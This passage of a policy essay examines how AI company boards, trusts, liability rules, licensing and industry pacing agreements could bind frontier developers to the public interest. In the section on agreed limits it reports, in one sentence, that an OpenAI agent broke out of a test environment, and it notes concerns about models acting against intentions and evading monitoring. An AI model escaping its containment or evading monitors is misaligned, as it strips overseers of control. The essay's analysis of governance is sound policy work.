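The weaker promise might still be right for the public if a pause would let a more careless competitor take the lead. But continuing development also protects Anthropic's revenue, and the company itself decides whether it is ahead and whether the risk is significant. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company will slow down frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason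 to sound like a normal business, so the prospectus may be a poor guide to what its leaders would do.

OpenAI had loosened its own rules in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework lets it reduce its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the reduction, and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI kept more conditions than Anthropic later did, but it too made its standards depend partly on what competitors do. The two companies compete for the same customers and engineers, and neither the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI nor the trust that oversees Anthropic prevented these changes.

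### Telling the explanations apart

A mission guardian can influence a company without ever voting. Managers may drop a reckless plan because they expect the safety committee to reject it. Counting visible interventions would miss such cases and understate what guardians achieve. Founders who are willing to create a trust are also likely to be more cautious than most, so comparing Anthropic with a less cautious company would attribute the effects of the founders' views to the trust.

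The explanations do lead to different predictions:

| If the main cause is | Outsiders should see |
| --- | --- |
| The board, trust or nonprofit | Managers changing a plan they wanted after a guardian objects, or becoming more cautious when a guardian gains power |
| The founders' views | Caution that began before the guardian had power and fades after the founders leave |
| Reputation and customers | Caution mostly where the public can see it, and about as much of it at ordinary companies |

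Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 best fits the founders' views, and Google's retreat from Project Maven fits concern about reputation and staff. Explaining most of the other decisions would require records that the companies have not published. Dated minutes would show whether the directors discussed Mythos Preview before or after Amodei decided, what the managers first proposed, and how much money they expected to lose. A record showing that OpenAI's managers argued for a launch and the safety committee then delayed it would be much stronger evidence than Kolter's testimony that nobody resisted.

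Decisions that bring no publicity would be especially useful evidence. A company that publicly restricts a model may be protecting its brand, but it gains no customers by quietly stopping its own engineers from using a dangerous one. Sincerity is harder to judge. Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press, in the article that ABC News carried, that people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" really believe their work is good for humanity. That belief could lead a founder to refuse a contract one week and rush out a model the next.

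The most informative case would be an open disagreement in which the founders and investors want to release a profitable model and the body meant to protect the public refuses. OpenAI's directors challenged their chief executive in 2023, but the dispute was about whether they could trust him, not about a particular release. Anthropic's trust is not publicly known to have opposed the founders on anything important. If it kept electing directors who accept large losses for safety after the founders left, that would be good evidence that the structure matters and not only the people who designed it.

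## What rules could bind boards more firmly to the public interest?

A company that is careful only because of its founders may stop being careful when they leave. Scholars and politicians have therefore proposed laws that would make caution depend less on who is in charge. Some would change who sits on the board or what directors know. These reforms are fairly easy to make, but a reformed board could still approve a dangerous release. Rules that require a company to pay for all the harm it causes, or to get a regulator's permission before a release, would affect that decision more directly but are harder to design.

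### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen want state company law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. Its three members would be independent directors with expertise in AI safety, recruited from universities, AI laboratories and other private companies. The committee would recommend safety rules to the full board, require regular audits and set up a structure for holding managers to the rules. Fan and Nguyen modelled it on the audit committees that oversee listed companies' accounts. They admit it would cost startups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies the expense.

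The ice-cream maker Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety. This proposal would prevent a similar gap at an AI startup. It would also force a change at Anthropic, whose safety and risk committee has two members, neither of them an AI safety researcher.

But a committee of specialists may share the developers' blind spots. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Tallarita (2023) concluded from OpenAI's crisis that AI companies need directors with "cognitive distance". According to Board Agenda, he meant that directors should see the risks differently from the people who build the systems. He thought the board that dismissed Sam Altman may have had too little of this distance because it included so many AI experts. A committee with an AI researcher, a former drug regulator and a nuclear engineer might satisfy him better than Fan and Nguyen's three specialists.

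A bigger problem is that the committee could only make recommendations to the board, and Fan and Nguyen ask it to study AI's risks and benefits "to the corporation". In the invented release example, such a committee could correctly report that releasing the model now would make the owners $1 billion better off. The rule also would not cover Alphabet and Meta, which are not startups.

### Publishing the agreements

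AI Lab Watch has pressed Anthropic to publish the agreement behind its trust, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI for more detail about its safety committee. A law could require every large AI developer to publish any agreement that determines who appoints directors, who can dissolve a body that protects the company's mission, or who can stop a release. American securities rules already make companies file many such documents when they sell shares to the public, but OpenAI has not gone public.

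Requiring companies to publish their voting agreements is probably the cheapest reform, and it would let outsiders check whether a guardian of the public interest has the powers the company advertises. But outsiders could do little about what they learned. Voting agreements also don't show every kind of power. In 2023, for example, Microsoft influenced OpenAI by offering jobs to its staff.

### Seats for the public and the staff

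The law professor Christopher Stone proposed public directors for large companies in his 1975 book *Where the Law Ends*. These directors would address the complaint that nobody elected the people who decide what humanity needs, and they could read documents that regulators never see.

A veto share, or "golden share", is a stronger version. Its holder receives no money from it but can block certain decisions. The American government obtained one in US Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. A similar share in an AI developer could let a public body block a sale of the company or the release of a model.

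Public directors can easily fail. In the 1860s Congress put government directors on the board of the Union Pacific railway, but they did not stop insiders from enriching themselves through Crédit Mobilier, the company that built the line. A government may also use its power for its own purposes. In February 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and board seats would have given it another way to do so. Giving an agency independent of the president a share that could only block releases would reduce this danger.

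Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, a 2018 bill that never passed, would have let employees elect at least 40% of the directors of very large American companies. In Germany, employees' representatives fill half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. At an AI company, directors elected by employees could tell the board about dangers that managers had played down.

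In a 2021 study, the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies founded shortly before and after a 1994 reform that ended the requirement for many new companies to have employee directors. Employee directors had little or no effect on wages, but companies with them invested more. The study did not cover safety, but it suggests that a minority of employee directors changes a company less than supporters or opponents expect.

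Giving employees of AI companies a vote would create a conflict of interest, because they also own shares. In 2023, about nine in ten of OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board responsible for the company's mission. Limiting the vote to employees without shares would avoid the conflict but exclude many of the engineers who understand the models best.

### Paying executives for safety

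Tallarita argues that directors need both independence from investors and a reason to pursue a social goal. One way to give them that reason is to change how companies pay their leaders. In 2010, Lucian Bebchuk and Holger Spamann proposed tying bank executives' pay to the value of the bank's bonds as well as its shares, because bondholders lose money when a bank's losses exceed what its shareholders have put in. An AI executive who held her company's bonds would also have more to lose from an accident that bankrupted it. But once the shares and bonds were both worthless, she would have no financial reason to care whether the accident cost $2 trillion or $5 trillion.

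Companies can also pay bonuses for meeting safety targets, but these may be too small to matter. After hackers breached Microsoft's systems, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his 2024 cash bonus, and the board cut it roughly in half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79 million, mostly because of stock awards.

In the release example, launching now makes the owners 0.1% richer on average. A founder with $20 billion in shares, about what each of Anthropic's founders had at the listing price, would gain $20 million before any gifts to charity. A safety bonus would have to be at least that large to cancel the incentive to launch, and someone would have to measure safety well enough to award it.

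### Letting more people sue

Many states based their benefit corporation laws on a model statute promoted by B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies socially responsible companies. The model lets a company's charter name outsiders who may sue to enforce its public purpose. Delaware gives this right only to shareholders with a large enough stake. Lawmakers could go further than the model and require AI developers' charters to name an attorney general or an independent organisation. This would help when all the shareholders with a large enough stake to sue have profited from the board's neglect of the public.

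People newly allowed to sue would still usually lose, because Delaware's courts accept almost any balance between profit and the public interest that informed and disinterested directors choose. Competitors might also pay for lawsuits to slow a company down. A wider right to sue would be more useful if the company's charter contained specific promises that a judge could check.

### Making the company pay for all the harm

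Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in 2024 that courts should apply it to the development of advanced AI and that the law should require developers to carry insurance.

Strict liability would matter a lot if fault were hard to prove. In the release example, launching now earns the owners $2 billion and adds a 0.1% chance of a $5 trillion accident. If victims had only a 50% chance of proving fault, the owners' expected loss would be $0.5 billion, and they would profit from launching whenever the added risk was below 0.4%. Strict liability would lower that threshold to 0.2%.

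But the owners would still release the model, because even under strict liability they could lose no more than the $1 trillion the company is worth. Limited liability protects them from paying the other $4 trillion.

Compulsory insurance could close the gap. Suppose insurers know the risk and charge exactly what they expect to pay out. If *p* is the added chance of an accident, *A* is what the company is worth and *K* is the amount of insurance, the owners' expected cost is

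*p*(*A* + *K*),

as long as *A* + *K* is no more than the total harm. Releasing the model pays only if this is less than $2 billion.

| Insurance required | Owners' expected cost at a 0.1% risk | Owners' result from releasing now | Highest added risk that pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1 billion | $1 billion better off | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | $2 billion | no gain or loss | 0.1% |
| $2 trillion | $3 billion | $1 billion worse off | 0.067% |
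| $4 trillion | $5 billion | $3 billion worse off | 0.04% |

With $4 trillion of insurance, the owners' limit matches the best limit for society, so a board that cared only about money would wait.

No insurer could sell that much cover. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital in 2024, less than the $1 trillion of cover needed just to make the owners indifferent. Insurers would also have to work out how much more to charge for an early release than for a late one. The United States has required insurance for nuclear power stations since 1957, but it caps what the industry must pay for an accident, currently at about $16 billion.

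Companies can make the problem worse by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary. If an AI subsidiary had only $50 billion in assets, and courts could not seize the parent company's, the owners would profit from any added risk below 4%. A law could prevent this by making the parent liable as well.

In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed ending limited liability for harm to outsiders. Shareholders would cover any shortfall in proportion to their stakes. Someone with $10,000 of shares in the $1 trillion company would owe another $40,000 after the accident. In theory this would make the owners wait, but cautious investors might sell to people whose money the courts could not reach, and many ordinary shareholders could not pay.

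Weil proposes charging companies for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When a smaller accident reveals that a company was taking such a risk, the court would add punitive damages to the victims' compensation. Suppose the early release also carries a 10% chance of a minor accident that shows the danger. Punitive damages of $40 billion would then add an expected cost of $4 billion, which equals the part of the harm that the owners would otherwise escape, and the company could afford it.

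But the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so a minor accident might not support an award close to $40 billion.

### Licences and private certificates

Licensing lets the government decide whether to allow a release before it can hurt anyone. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body later that year. If such an agency allowed only releases with an added risk below 0.04%, the board in the example would have to wait, whatever its members thought about shareholders' interests.

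The agency would still have to estimate the risk, and its experts might disagree as much as a company's directors do. Requiring a licence might also protect large companies from smaller rivals that can't afford the paperwork. Altman himself told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. He proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that met its certifier's higher standard of care would be protected from injury lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball would certify companies rather than individual models. He notes that earlier rules that identified dangerous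 models by their size would have missed the first models trained to reason at length. Certifying the whole company would also cover models that only its own staff use.

Certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, and Ball includes safeguards against this. These safeguards matter because certification could make an early release more profitable. If the accident in the release example resulted from misuse, a certified company would no longer expect to lose $1 billion in court, so its owners' gain from releasing early would double to $2 billion.

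### Limits that companies agree on

Boards might also be more willing to wait if their competitors waited too. Suppose $1.5 billion of the $2 billion from the early release would come from competitors' customers. If every company delayed, the owners would give up only the remaining $0.5 billion and avoid an expected loss of $1 billion, so even a board that cared only about money would prefer to wait.

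On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such an arrangement in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman also disclosed that one of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment in September, and that the company had paused work on its strongest models in response.

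The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next in a text, its loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*,

and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower figure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own scores to start the process, although they help competitors see where the company stands. He is OpenAI's chief scientist.

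Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores too and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in relying on perplexity. One is that perplexity takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, against 149 for o3. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

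Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without reducing its ability. Third, he worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. He would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

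Other researchers have estimated how much a perplexity limit could slow AI progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that models with downloadable weights improved about half as fast as usual when their perplexity stayed the same. If the same is true of leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, concluded that a limit would help somewhat, but less than other ways of slowing progress.

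### What competition law allows

Competition (antitrust) law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They argue that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation. Their complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

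AI companies that agree to limit competition may not be able to defend the agreement by saying it was made for safety. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to weigh safety against competition in this way. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed specialists by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one expert thought the decision might rule out the same defence for AI companies. Others thought existing law allowed a distinction between narrow safety cooperation and an agreement not to compete. Most opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities, such as a letter from the Justice Department stating whether it would challenge a particular plan.

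Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies need not wait for one to start work. By October AI companies were seeking a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implied that the companies wanted to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Hawley told a Senate hearing that he would never agree to an exemption.

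The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to release models more slowly could also keep prices high. But directors may not knowingly break competition law, even to benefit humanity. Without legal clarity, a careful board can safely adopt only its own limit and hope that others copy it, which gives up the main advantage of an agreement. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would avoid this problem.

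### Can better boards replace regulation?

Tallarita thinks rules can't bind boards more firmly to the public interest, at least where catastrophic risks are concerned. Companies have tried to restrain the profit motive with unusual structures, but he wrote in 2023 that nobody had designed one that was "waterproof". He suggested that the best hope for private governance was to make safety profitable, but doubted this was possible. His main argument is that if an AI system becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for even a safety-minded board to switch it off. He therefore wants governments to take responsibility for the risk and sees good corporate governance as a help during the transition.

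Defenders of boards can reply that governments act more slowly and know less than boards do. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect more than four years later. A board can halt a training run on the day it decides to. Directors can also demand to see unreleased models and internal test results, while a regulator may learn about a danger only after the company reports it.

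This is a good argument for having capable boards in the meantime, but it doesn't show that they are enough. Directors know only what they ask for or what managers tell them, they can stop only their own company, and their greater speed helps only if they are willing to act.

A law could also make use of what directors know. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to personally certify their companies' accounts. A similar rule could require an AI company's directors to sign a statement before each major release, confirming that they had read the test results and that the estimated risk was below a limit set by law. The directors would still be the first to judge the risk, but the public's representatives would set the limit, and anyone who knowingly signed a false statement would break the law.
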